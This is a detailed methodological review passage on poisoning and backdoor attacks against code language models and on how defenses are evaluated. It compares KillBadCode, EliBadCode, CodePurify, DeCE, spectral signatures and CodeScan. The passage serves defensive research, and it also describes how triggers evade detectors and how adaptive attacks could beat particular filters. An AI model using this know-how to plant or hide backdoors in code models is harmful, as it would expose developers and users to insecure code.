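- **Batch size.** This is the number of samples that the model processes before each update of its weights. With 10 poisoned samples in 10,000, the average success rate was above 80% at a batch size of 1 and below 5% at a batch size of 32.
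- **Training time.** With five poisoned samples, a fixed trigger in CodeT5+ worked more than 90% of the time after four passes through the data, but only about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to memorize the poisoned functions as a whole instead of the trigger.
- **Trigger length.** Also with five poisoned samples, fixed triggers with one to five extra tokens succeeded 2.4% of the time on average in CodeT5+, and those with six to ten extra tokens 29.6%.

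Their results also show that the share of poisoned samples is not enough to predict whether a backdoor will work. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the backdoor never worked in a training set of 10,000 samples, one of which was poisoned. At the same rate in a set of 200,000, with 20 poisoned samples, it worked with all three kinds of trigger in both CodeT5 and CodeT5+. NPV has the same limitation because it is also a share. An NPV of 99.99% means one remaining poisoned sample in a small dataset and dozens in a large one.

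The absolute number of poisoned samples isn't enough to predict whether the backdoor works either. Twenty poisoned samples with a fixed trigger gave a success rate of 82.9% on CodeT5 in a training set of 300,000, but only 2.2% in the full set of 454,451. On PLBART, twenty had no effect at any set size from 100,000 to 300,000.

The samples a filter misses can also differ from those it catches. When Le and colleagues used CodeT5's vectors to filter adaptive triggers at a 5% poisoning rate, the poisoned functions that got through had an average of 31 trigger insertions, compared with 60 in those the filter caught. If functions with fewer insertions teach the model less about the trigger, that could be another reason why 280 of them had no effect. With CodeBERT's vectors, however, the missed functions had slightly more insertions than the caught ones.

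The result for the adaptive trigger conflicts with *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, where the same kind of trigger survived spectral signatures with an ASR-D of 91% to 96%, also at 5% poison and on Python summaries. In that study, the filter caught only a few percent of the adaptive samples in most settings, so retraining still included most of the 15,000, whereas Le and colleagues' filter caught about 94% at its best. The difference might come from the number of directions, since the earlier study's main results use one to three, or from how much data each filter removed. A variable trigger seems harder to find but also harder to learn, and which effect matters more depends on whether the filter catches it.

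Once only a few poisoned samples remain, spectral signatures may not find them. Wang and colleagues ran the method on a set with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and another with 20 in 300,000, and it found none in either. But they describe scoring samples along the top direction only, which is the kind of setting that failed at 1% poison in Le and colleagues' experiments. The method might have worked better with ten or fifty directions.

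To find out whether a filter removes enough poisoned samples, a researcher could measure how many the backdoor needs. They could train models with, say, 10, 50, 100 and 500 poisoned samples, see where the backdoor starts to work, and compare that number with how many poisoned samples the filter misses. This would take four training runs per trigger instead of one per configuration.

### Is NPV a better guide than recall?

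Le and colleagues recommend that researchers replace recall with NPV when they lack the resources to measure ASR-D. They base this on Spearman's rank correlation between each score and 1 − ASR-D, which they used instead of ASR-D so that a higher value always means a better defense. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the configurations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

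| Settings compared | Recall | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| All 252 | 0.311 | 0.761 |
| 1% poison only | 0.863 | 0.871 |
| 5% poison only | −0.045 | 0.569 |
| 10% poison only | 0.010 | 0.568 |

NPV looks far better, but the two scores are closely related. Let *N* be the number of samples, *p* the poison rate and *r* the share of the data that the filter removes. The filter misses *pN*(1 − recall) poisoned samples and keeps (1 − *r*)*N* samples in all. The poisoned share of what it keeps is the ratio of these two numbers, so

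$$\text{NPV} = 1 - \frac{p\,(1 - \text{recall})}{1 - r}$$

For the fixed trigger above, this gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.029 / 0.85, or 99.83%.

If the poison rate *p* and the removal share *r* stay the same, NPV rises with recall, so the two scores rank all configurations identically. NPV can be a better guide than recall only when *p* or *r* varies.

The poison rate varies across the 252 settings, which probably explains much of NPV's overall advantage. Suppose a filter removes 15,000 of 100,000 samples. It leaves 1,000 poisoned samples if it catches none of the poison at a 1% poison rate, or 90% of it at a 10% rate. NPV is 98.8% in both cases, but recall is 0% in the first and 90% in the second. NPV is more informative here because it reflects how much poison remains in the new model's training data. The backdoors were also easier to remove at 1% poison, which raises NPV's correlation further.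 But a defender choosing settings for one dataset has only one poison rate, so NPV loses this advantage.

The results within a single poison rate are harder to understand. At 1% poison the two correlations are almost equal, as the formula predicts. At 5% and 10% they differ by more than 0.55, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Each of these groups combines configurations that remove 10% of the data with others that remove 15%, so *r* varies slightly. This changes the fraction in the formula by only about 6%, which can reorder configurations only if they miss nearly the same number of poisoned samples. When two configurations have equal recall, NPV is higher for the one that removes less data, but in these experiments removing more worked better on average. Mixing the two removal rates should therefore, if anything, have made NPV look worse than recall.

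The gap could arise from a calculation error, or because the three attacks poisoned noticeably different numbers of samples at the same nominal rate. Without the values for each configuration, the correlations at 5% and 10% are weak grounds for preferring NPV.

Le and colleagues' additional experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, shows how uninformative either score may be. With a grammar-based trigger at 1% poison, NPV was 99.9568% with both ten and fifty directions, but ASR-D was 100% with ten and 50% with fifty. With a fixed trigger, ASR-D was 100% both times, even though NPV was above 99.9%. All the Qwen success rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight test inputs, and the drop from 100% to 50% may be partly due to chance.

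### When poison improves the test score

Spectral signatures require an estimate of the poison rate to decide how many samples to delete and, according to Le and colleagues, how many directions to use. They suggest estimating the rate roughly from a side effect of poisoning. If the attacker poisons the whole dataset before the defender splits it into training and test sets, the test set also contains triggers, with the attacker's summaries as the "correct" answers. A backdoored model reproduces these summaries exactly and gets a perfect score on them, which Le and colleagues found raised BLEU by up to 46%.

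The size of the effect is about what one would expect. If a model normally scores 17.3 and 10% of the test samples earn 100 points, the average is 0.9 × 17.3 + 0.1 × 100, or 25.6, an increase of 48%. A much higher score on the defender's own test set than on public benchmarks is therefore a warning sign. A successful filter can also appear to damage the model, because without the backdoor the model loses those perfect scores and its BLEU on the poisoned test set falls, even if its summaries of ordinary functions are as good as before.

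At a 1% poison rate, the same calculation gives a rise of only 0.8 points, which a defender could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs. Le and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a low poison rate when there is no large discrepancy. But every poisoned sample in this attack has the same summary, so at that rate one sentence would appear 1,000 times in a dataset of 100,000 functions. Counting duplicate summaries is a much simpler test that would find this sentence and the functions it belongs to without training any model.

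## Can the published results of different defenses be ranked?

Mostly they can't, because researchers test each new defense on their own choice of tasks, models, triggers and metrics. Even when two papers use the same attack on the same model, their results can conflict. Four defenses made for code (KillBadCode, DeCE, CodePurify and EliBadCode) are a good example.

### Four defenses and their tests

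KillBadCode, the filter that looks for tokens whose removal makes code more predictable, learns what normal code looks like from about 2,000 clean snippets. According to *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, it adds up the gains in predictability from removing each token across the dataset, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and removes every sample that contains one. Adding up the gains matters because a harmless token can easily look odd in a single function.

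Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested their modified training loss, DeCE, mainly on models that write or repair code (*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*).

*CodePurify* presents a defense that cleans inputs while the model is in use. The defense masks each identifier and each statement in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. In a poisoned input, the trigger should account for nearly all of the change, while in a clean input the changes should be spread across many elements. If the changes are concentrated, CodeBERT replaces the most influential element with something harmless.

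EliBadCode combines trigger inversion with unlearning, and the unlearning step changes only the model's last layer.

| | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | before training | during training | in use | after training |
| Access needed | training data, about 2,000 clean snippets | training data, control of training | queries with confidence scores, clean samples for tuning | weights, clean labeled samples |
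| Tasks | defect detection, clone detection, code search, code repair | code generation, code repair, two classification tasks | defect detection, clone detection, code repair | defect detection, clone detection, code search |
| Models | CodeBERT, one test on StarCoder (1 billion parameters) | several, 125 million to 7 billion parameters | two code models | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder, one test on StarCoder (1 billion) |
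| Triggers | dead code, altered names | words or sentence structure in requests, dead code, altered names | dead code, altered names | altered names |
| Poison rate | 1% in the main tests | 0.1% to 5% | two rates | 2% |
| Metrics | recall, false positives, ASR or ANR, task score | ASR, task score | ASR, task score | ASR or ANR, task score |
| Main result | recall of 100%; ASR in defect detection falls from 99.2% to 33.5% | lower ASR than other training-time defenses | average ASR 12% to 40% lower than with the best rival defense | ASR in defect detection falls from 99.8% to 2.6% for one attack |

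The main results are not even the same kind of number. CodePurify's is relative to other defenses, so it means little without their scores.

The papers on KillBadCode, DeCE and EliBadCode don't use any of the other three defenses as a baseline. All three include ONION, a defense from natural language processing that removes out-of-place words, but its results can't be used to compare the defenses because *Show Me Your Code!* scores it by the poisoned samples it finds, while *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* scores it by the attacks that still succeed.

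Chen and colleagues compared all four approaches with one another in their study of natural backdoors. But nobody had poisoned the models they used, so their results can't be used to rank the defenses against planted triggers.

### The same attack, opposite rankings

The most closely matched results in two of the papers come from testing KillBadCode and EliBadCode against BadCode, an attack that adds a short token such as `rb` to names in the code. Both tests used CodeBERT and the same datasets for defect detection and code search, but the poison rates differed (1% and 2%). The table gives the attack's result before and after each defense.

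| Task and measure | KillBadCode | Clean model in the KillBadCode tests | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, ASR | 100% → 27.0% | 27.8% | 99.5% → 2.0% |
| Clone detection, ASR | 100% → 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% → 8.1% |
| Code search, ANR (higher is safer) | 4.7% → 55.8% | 46.3% | 10.6% → 25.7% |

EliBadCode appears far better at defect detection, and KillBadCode appears better at the other two tasks. Much of this difference comes from errors that the clean model also makes. KillBadCode brought the defect detector back to the clean model's level, so the remaining 27% are ordinary misses that the backdoor didn't cause.

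EliBadCode's 2% is well below that level, which may reflect overcorrection. Its unlearning step penalizes the model for answering "not defective" when the recovered trigger is present. The two papers may also count ordinary misses differently. Testing the trigger on non-defective functions would help show whether the model overcorrects.

In code search, EliBadCode undid only part of the attack. Its developers acknowledge that the snippets the attack had moved did not return to their original position, which had been around the middle of the results.

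The strength of the attack before any defense also varies. Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a code-generation dataset by inserting a short tag once into each chosen request. The attack worked 18% of the time on CodeBERT and 97% on CodeT5, so a perfect defense would lower the success rate by 18 points on one and 97 on the other.

Small changes in the poison rate can matter just as much. In code repair with CodeT5, a function-name trigger succeeded 0.04% of the time at a poison rate of 0.1%, and 99.2% of the time at 0.5%. An average over many settings depends as much on which settings were included as on the defense.

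### What a review of 183 defenses found

The problem extends beyond code. *SoK* examined how 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 evaluated backdoor defenses, mostly for image models. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories). Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defense takes to run.

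Most of the attacks changed the labels of the poisoned samples. Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct and so are harder to notice, were rare. By the paper's count, about 58% of the defenses considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to pass it, although its introduction says defenses are almost never tested against such attackers.

The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, all on images, with about 15 defenses, five attacks and four model architectures. The best defense changed with the dataset:

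- On MNIST, a training-time defense called PDB did best, with accuracy near 99% and an ASR below 10%.
- On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leader overall was NAD, a method for repairing finished models. It left an ASR of about 25%.
- On ImageNet-1K, only a data filter called Metasift worked, with an ASR of at most 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. PDB failed there.

Metasift would have looked useless in a study that used only CIFAR-100, where it reduced average accuracy to about 9–13%. The reviewers used each defense's default settings and acknowledge this probably underestimates some of them. Part of the variation may therefore reflect poor tuning, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would also have trouble tuning a defense.

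Chance also affected the results. When the reviewers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses.

Most of the review's recommendations are about good experimental practice and apply to code without changes: publish the source code, repeat every run and report the spread, measure running time, and check what the defense does to a model without a backdoor. The papers on code defenses give further reasons for some of these:

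- **Source code.** KillBadCode's developers had to rebuild a rival defense, CodeDetector, from its description. It performed poorly, its authors did not answer their questions, and they left the results out of the paper.
- **Tuning.** KillBadCode depends heavily on how it splits code into tokens. In defect detection, its average recall was 100% with the tokenizer of the language model CodeLlama and 8.4% with CodeBERT's. A rival team that picked the wrong one would conclude that the filter doesn't work.
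- **Clean models.** EliBadCode raised no false alarms on clean models, but the test included only six of them. With so few, a true false alarm rate of almost 40% would still be compatible with the result.

CodePurify shows how hard it can be to rebuild a defense from its description. Its paper turns the confidence changes $I_i$ into shares and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

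$$P_i = \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

The defense treats an input as poisoned if *H* is below a threshold, and the paper recommends 0.1 when no clean samples are available for tuning. But a confidence change can't exceed 1, so no share can be more than *e* (about 2.7) times as large as another. With natural logarithms, the minimum *H* is therefore 0.58 for an input with two elements and higher for longer inputs, so the formula as written would never flag anything at that threshold. The software presumably scales the scores differently, but a team working from the paper alone would have to guess how.

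Other recommendations have to be adapted to code. The review recommends including attacks that are hard to detect in different ways, for instance in an image's pixels or a model's internal vectors. For code, a similar range might include triggers that are hard to detect with a token model, by human review or with a detector that examines internal vectors. Different model families are easy to include, since CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder have different architectures.

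Clean-label attacks exist for code too. In the BadCode attack on code search, the poisoned snippet still matches its query, so no label is wrong.

The review's call for defenses that work on any kind of data seems less useful for code. Code defenses can use compilers, parsers and test suites, and ignoring these tools gives up an advantage that image defenses never had. The reviewers themselves note that specialized defenses are often more reliable in industry.

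### When the trigger changes

Ye and colleagues tested four general-purpose detectors on triggers that rewrite coding style and on three older kinds of trigger that alter names or insert dead code. The detectors were activation clustering; spectral signatures; BadActs, which looks for abnormal activations inside the model; and DAN, which measures how far a sample lies from clean ones in the model's internal layers. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each detector caught on CodeT5 at a 10% poison rate.

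| Detector | AFRAIDOOR (names vary) | Fixed token in names | Dead code | Style rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 44.7% | 99.2% | 40.0% | 16.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 81.7% | 65.6% | 43.6% | 19.5% |
| BadActs | 67.0% | 34.4% | 51.6% | 16.9% |
| DAN | 71.8% | 58.4% | 73.2% | 21.1% |

A different detector performs best on each of the three older triggers, and none does well against style rewriting. Activation clustering was worse than guessing against style rewriting, because it flagged 23.2% of the clean samples and only 16.1% of the poisoned ones.

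The order changes again on StarCoder. Spectral signatures came last against dead code, with 23.2%, but second against style rewriting, with 30.3%. BadActs and DAN caught about 62% of the dead-code samples and less than 4% of the rewritten ones.

The paper's summary figure for this effect is unclear. The abstract gives detection rates for style rewriting as on average "over 25.13%" lower than for the older triggers, which suggests the figure is a difference between rates, but the results section gives 25.13% as an upper limit on the detection rate itself. In the cross-model results, the average rate for style rewriting was 18.4% on CodeT5 and 21.1% on StarCoder, compared with 60.9% and 58.1% for the older triggers, so the gaps are about 43 and 37 percentage points.

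Ye and colleagues also asked ten large language models to rewrite poisoned code in a standard style. On average, this disrupted 63.45% of the style triggers and 97.03% of the older triggers. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters disrupted the most style triggers (76.7%), and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 disrupted the fewest (48.2%). Ye and colleagues call the Qwen model the most effective, apparently because they read the scale backwards. These percentages don't measure how often the attack still worked on a trained model.

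Enforcing a fixed coding style had even less consistent results. For one style trigger at a 5% poison rate, the ASR was 89.1% without a defense. A rule that imposed a different form of the same construct lowered it to 7.2%, an unrelated rule left it at 89.0%, and a rule that imposed the trigger's own form raised it to 99.2%. A paper that tested only one of these rules could report that enforcing a style works well, has no effect or strengthens the attack.

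Style rewriting can be less effective for the attacker than fixed tokens or dead code. In defect detection with a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded 70.5% of the time, while the other two succeeded more than 99% of the time. At a 5% poisoning rate, its success rate rose to 93.2%.

This study did not include any of the four code defenses. However, *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested KillBadCode against a new attack, STAB. Like AFRAIDOOR, STAB renames variables differently in each function, but it is designed to work even if the victim's training data differs from the attacker's. The victim models predicted method names or wrote summaries, and the poison rate was 5%.

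On CodeT5, KillBadCode caught nearly all dead-code samples, and none of those attacks worked after filtering. It caught only 23% to 29% of AFRAIDOOR's samples and 18% to 24% of STAB's. In tests where attacker and victim used different data, STAB succeeded an average of 73.2% of the time after filtering, compared with 80.1% without a defense.

This doesn't contradict KillBadCode's perfect recall, which was measured on fixed tokens, dead code and a simpler form of renaming. The filter looks for a few tokens that are out of place across the whole dataset, and a trigger that varies from function to function produces fewer such tokens. AFRAIDOOR dates from 2023, so KillBadCode could have tested it. EliBadCode did, and reduced AFRAIDOOR's ASR to about 10% in defect detection. The two results can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tasks and measures differ.

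Another apparent conflict probably comes from how the papers calculate their scores. KillBadCode's F1 score is 92% to 99% on dead code in its own paper but only 35% to 45% in Chang and colleagues' tests, although recall is about 100% in both. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

The original paper gives a false positive rate of 3.03% for fixed dead code in defect detection. At a poison rate of 1%, the filter would delete about three clean samples for every poisoned one, giving a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40%. The published precision is 95%, which makes sense only if the researchers calculated it on roughly equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples. The filter may have performed similarly in both studies, but the lower F1 is closer to what a defender would see when poison is rare.

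### Attackers who know the defense

KillBadCode and EliBadCode have both passed adaptive tests, but the tests were fairly mild. KillBadCode's developers tried two attacks that chose more natural triggers, and the filter still caught about 95% to 96% of the poisoned samples on average. But the attacks used CodeBERT to judge or generate natural-looking triggers, while the filter relies on a much simpler model of token order. The same paper reports that CodeBERT hardly distinguishes trigger tokens from ordinary ones. An attacker who knew the defense would optimize against the filter's own model.

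They also tried the very common word "get" as a trigger. The code still looked natural, but the attack was weak because "get" already occurs in 61% of the Python functions. This is an obstacle for attackers who use a single common token, but it doesn't rule out triggers made from unusual combinations of common elements.

EliBadCode's adaptive test varied only the trigger's length. The defense searches for a five-token trigger, and the test used triggers of five, seven and ten tokens. In defect detection, the ASR after the defense was 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8%, respectively. The longer triggers were extensions of the shortest one, so finding part of them could be enough for the defense to work. A harder test would target the search itself, for example with a backdoor that responds only to two separate changes in the code. The search might miss such a backdoor because it puts its candidate trigger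 in one identifier at a time.

### Can several weak layers make a strong defense?

Defenders can reply that no single defense has to stop every attack. A company could filter its data with KillBadCode, train with DeCE, run EliBadCode on the trained model and screen inputs with CodePurify. This is sensible because these defenses act at different stages and look for different signs of an attack.

There is some evidence that combining defenses helps. Yang and colleagues report that DeCE protects better when combined with ONION or input paraphrasing. EliBadCode used the trigger recovered by its search to help ONION and another input filter, AttDef, recognize suspicious tokens. This lowered the ASR to 0% on two attacks without any unlearning, but the paper doesn't report how often the combination removed harmless tokens from clean inputs.

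Assuming that the layers fail independently is risky. If one layer misses 20% of attacks and a second misses 25%, together they miss 5% when their failures are independent, but 20% when the second misses everything that gets past the first. Only testing the full stack can show which case applies.

The benefit of combining detectors depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a defender deletes every sample that at least one of the four detectors flags. Based on Ye and colleagues' figures for style rewriting on CodeT5, this would remove about 56% of the poisoned samples and 32% of the clean ones if the detectors' errors were independent. If the errors overlapped fully, it would remove only 21% of the poisoned samples. Even with independent errors, about 6.7% of the remaining data would be poisoned, and in the same study a 5% poison rate was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

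Layers can also interfere with each other. A filter that removes most of the poison may leave a weaker backdoor, which could be harder for EliBadCode's search to find. To support layering, a study would therefore have to report the ASR of the whole stack on the same triggers, the result with each layer removed in turn, the combined loss on clean data, and the result against an attack designed to beat the full stack.

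### A minimum protocol for a fair comparison

A fair comparison doesn't require every defense to have the same access, but it does require the same attacks and the same final measurement. At a minimum, the testers would:

- **Share the material.** Start from the same poisoned datasets and train an undefended model on each. KillBadCode and DeCE would receive the data, and EliBadCode and CodePurify the trained models.
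- **Vary the trigger.** Include fixed dead code, names that vary between functions, and style rewriting. Add a trigger in the English request if the model takes one.
- **Confirm the attack.** Use at least two poison rates and report the undefended ASR for each model.
- **Measure the end result.** Count how often the fully defended system gives the attack target on triggered inputs, next to a clean model on the same inputs. Recall can help to explain the result but can't replace it.
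- **Measure the damage.** Report performance on ordinary inputs, and run each defense on clean models and clean data too.
- **Tune equally.** Give each defense the same tuning budget, on triggers that don't appear in the final test, and then fix its settings.
- **Attack the defense itself.** Design at least one attack against the scoring rule and the models that the defense really uses.
- **Repeat and publish.** Train each model at least three times, report the spread and the running time, and release the code and the poisoned data.

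Two tasks, two models, four triggers, two poison rates and three repetitions would require 96 poisoned models, plus 12 clean ones. KillBadCode and DeCE would each need another 108 training runs, while the other two defenses could reuse the undefended models. That makes 324 runs, or about 970 GPU hours at TrojanedCM's rate of three hours per model. The adaptive attacks and EliBadCode's searches would add to this, but a university group could still manage the total.

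The testers should then rank defenses only against others that need similar access, with a separate ranking for each kind of trigger. A company that can't see the training data can't filter it, so knowing that the best filter beats the best input screen doesn't help it choose a defense.

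## How is a defense scored when the model writes code?

A tester can tell whether an attack on a defect detector worked by comparing two labels. But a model that writes code can write the same security hole in many ways, and it sometimes writes insecure code even if nobody has tampered with it. The tester therefore needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack, and the choice of rule can change the result as much as the defense does.

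### When does insecure code count as an attack?

In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) planted backdoors in three sizes of the code-completion model CodeGen, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. One attack aimed to make the model suggest `send_file`, a function in the web framework Flask that can let outsiders read private files, instead of the safer `send_from_directory`. They requested ten completions per prompt and reported both the share of all completions that contained the insecure call and the share of prompts with at least one such completion.

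The smallest model, fine-tuned only on clean data, used the insecure call in 5% of its completions, but 18% of the prompts produced it at least once in ten tries. A clean-model baseline is therefore even more necessary for the per-prompt measure than for the per-completion measure.

At a poison rate of 0.2%, 35% of the triggered prompts led to the insecure call at least once, which the paper describes as moderate success. However, 36% of the prompts without the trigger did too. The poison had made the model about twice as likely to write the insecure call whether or not the trigger was present, so this model had no backdoor in the usual sense. At a poison rate of 1%, the model did have a backdoor, because the trigger raised the share of prompts that led to the insecure call from 17% to 83%.

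Even a call that the trigger clearly caused may be harmless. `send_file` is dangerous only if a user can influence which file it sends, and many of the study's other insecure calls are also exploitable only with input from an attacker.

### Five ways to judge the code

| Method | Attacks it can miss | What it can wrongly count as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | the same flaw written differently | ordinary uses of the same call |
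| Static analyzer | disguised flaws | risky calls that nobody can exploit |
| LLM judge | flaws disguised to fool that model | harmless or invalid code that resembles a flaw |
| Human review | subtle flaws, especially in large samples | unusual but safe code |
| Running tests | hidden behavior that no test checks | ordinary bugs |

Matching a text pattern works well when the attacker always uses the same code. Yang and colleagues used this method to score their Verilog defense, where the attack target is two lines that secretly copy a circuit's input into an extra register. Tests could not have detected the attack, because the extra register doesn't affect the circuit's normal output.

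Static analyzers can disagree widely with other judges. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three methods meant to make models write safer code, using CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python problems covering 44 types of vulnerability. For PromSec, a method that repairs insecure code, the analyzers CodeQL and Bandit rated 98.5% and 80.7% of the outputs secure, while GPT-4o rated only 20.6% secure.

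LLM judges have improved quickly. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 300 vulnerable snippets, half disguised to fool static analyzers and half to fool GPT-4.

| Judge | Disguised from static analyzers | Disguised from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% (67% with a hint) | 12% (23% with a hint) |
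| GPT-5 mini | 95% (100%) | 95% (98%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (99%) | 89% (100%) |

The hint was the name of the vulnerability to look for. It mattered a lot in some cases. Without it, GPT-5.4 recognized only 3 of 10 disguised snippets that opened a server to every network interface. All 300 snippets were vulnerable, so the benchmark measures misses but does not measure false alarms, and a judge that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

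A defense's score also depends on which output the tester examines. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defends small models that write reasoning steps for a separate code-writing model. The attack changes an operator in those steps. At a 6% poison rate, the defense lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark from 81% to 19%, measured on the reasoning steps rather than the code. Without a defense, the attack changed each of four code models' count of solved problems by at most one on that benchmark and at most two on a second. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 21 prompts. If so, the 19% is 4 out of 21, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 42%.

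### Why a search for repeated tokens fails on code

Yan and colleagues built CodeScan to find out whether a finished model has learned to write a particular kind of insecure code. It needs only query access. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the attack target, it tends to write the rest even without the trigger, and CodeScan relies on this side effect of poisoning instead of searching for the trigger.

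BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, uses the same effect. It adds one token at a time to a set of harmless prompts and checks how the model continues. If the model assigns a high probability to the same continuation whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that continuation as the attack target. BAIT's Q-score is the average probability of the continuation's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

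BAIT can fail on code in two ways. A poisoned model may write `with open("index.html") as f:` after one prompt and `with open("order.html") as f:` after another. The lines do the same thing, but the file names differ, so BAIT may stop searching. A clean model that has just written `month` may list the months of the year after every prompt, which BAIT may flag as an attack target.

BAIT recovered the attack target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models, even when Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token. CodeScan recovered the target in 82.

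### How CodeScan compares structures

The defender first chooses a class of vulnerability and supplies 20 pieces of ordinary code, each cut off just before a security-sensitive call. CodeScan then does the following for each token in a vocabulary:

1. It adds the token to all 20 prompts and lets the model write up to 60 more tokens.
2. It turns each line into a syntax tree, replaces names, values and arguments with placeholders, and groups the continuations whose trees match.
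3. It checks whether one group dominates. If so, it keeps that group and moves to the next line.
4. When no group dominates any longer or the code ends, it takes the shared lines and restores the missing details by majority vote. This step is necessary because a single argument can decide whether a call is safe.
5. It asks GPT-5 mini whether the result contains the chosen vulnerability. If the answer is yes, it flags the model and stops.

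A group dominates if it has more than five members and at least twice as many as the next largest. If no group dominates, CodeScan computes the entropy of the group sizes, a measure of evenness that CodePurify also uses. If the entropy is more than 85% of its maximum (log₂ *K* for *K* groups), the continuations are too varied, and CodeScan stops searching that branch. If it is lower, CodeScan follows the two largest groups.

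For example, when the groups have sizes 14, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, one is clearly the largest. When the sizes are 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, no single group stands out and the entropy is 2.85 out of a possible 3, so CodeScan stops there.

### What the 117 models showed

The main test used three models with about 7 billion parameters each: CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Yan and colleagues trained 28 poisoned and 9 clean versions of each, for a total of 84 poisoned and 27 clean models. They also tested CodeScan on six poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters, and it detected all six. Training took about 2,800 GPU hours, or roughly a day per model.

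The poisoned models came from four attacks. SIMPLE puts the insecure code openly into the training data, and COVERT hides it in comments. TrojanPuzzle leaves out a token that the model learns to copy from the trigger. CodeBreaker has a language model rewrite the insecure code until detectors miss it. Half of the 84 models had an explicit trigger, and the other half had learned to write the insecure code whenever the task called for similar code.

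The three vulnerability classes were building web pages in a way that allows cross-site scripting, disabling certificate checks, and opening servers to all network interfaces. The comparison covered BAIT, BAIT with GPT-5 mini checking its findings, and a baseline that skips the structural analysis and only asks GPT-5 mini to find a shared vulnerability in the 20 continuations. The counts in the first row were calculated from the published rates.

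| | CodeScan | LLM only | BAIT + LLM | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged with the right target (of 84) | 81 | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| Average F1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Clean models flagged (of 27) | 2 (7.41%) | 3 (11.11%) | 0 | 19 (70.37%) |
| Average scan of a poisoned model | 58 min | 2 h 56 min | 5 h 19 min | 4 h 32 min |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but in three cases the code it recovered was not the attack target. Only these three errors lower its F1. The score excludes the clean models, so a scanner could flag every one of them and still have an F1 of 0.98.

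The LLM-only baseline is nearly as accurate as CodeScan. CodeScan's structural analysis mainly saves time and money, because it leaves far fewer snippets for the LLM to process. In one group of tests that both methods passed, the LLM-only scans used about 1.8 million tokens and cost $2.68 on average, compared with 70,000 tokens and 2 cents for CodeScan. The paper's headline speed-up of 5.5 times is relative to BAIT with an LLM, which found few of the attack targets. CodeScan is about three times as fast as the LLM-only baseline.

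After the six-hour limit on each scan, every method except CodeScan, including the baseline, got one more try with the correct first token, which a real defender wouldn't know. In three groups totaling 14 models, the LLM-only scans averaged slightly over six hours, so they must have found the target through this hint.

### What an alarm would mean

CodeScan raised two false alarms on 27 clean models, too small a sample to estimate the false positive rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 24.3%. The sample is also too small to show that CodeScan raises fewer false alarms than the LLM-only baseline, which raised three.

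The value of an alarm depends on how common poisoned models are. If π is the share of audited models that are poisoned, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged model is really poisoned is

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned and CodeScan catches every poisoned model. For every 1,000 models scanned, it would flag the poisoned one and about 74 clean ones, so only 1.3% of flagged models would be poisoned. That share ranges from 0.4% to 10% across the confidence interval for the false positive rate. If there were already good reason to suspect the models and one in ten was poisoned, the share would be 60%.

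If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be true. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Training that many would be very expensive, but testers could use public models they have good reason to trust.

False alarms should also become more common as the defender checks more classes. The published rates imply that Yan and colleagues checked each clean model for only one class, using nine models per class and getting 0, 1 and 1 false alarms in the three classes. If errors in different classes are independent, checking a clean model for all three would raise a false alarm about 21% of the time, and checking it for all 44 types in CodeSecEval at the average false-alarm rate would almost always raise one.

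Those checks would also be slow. Nothing in a clean model should make CodeScan stop early, so a scan can take the full six hours for each class, or 11 days for 44 classes. A defender who checks fewer classes will miss any backdoor outside the list, including one whose target isn't a known type of vulnerability.

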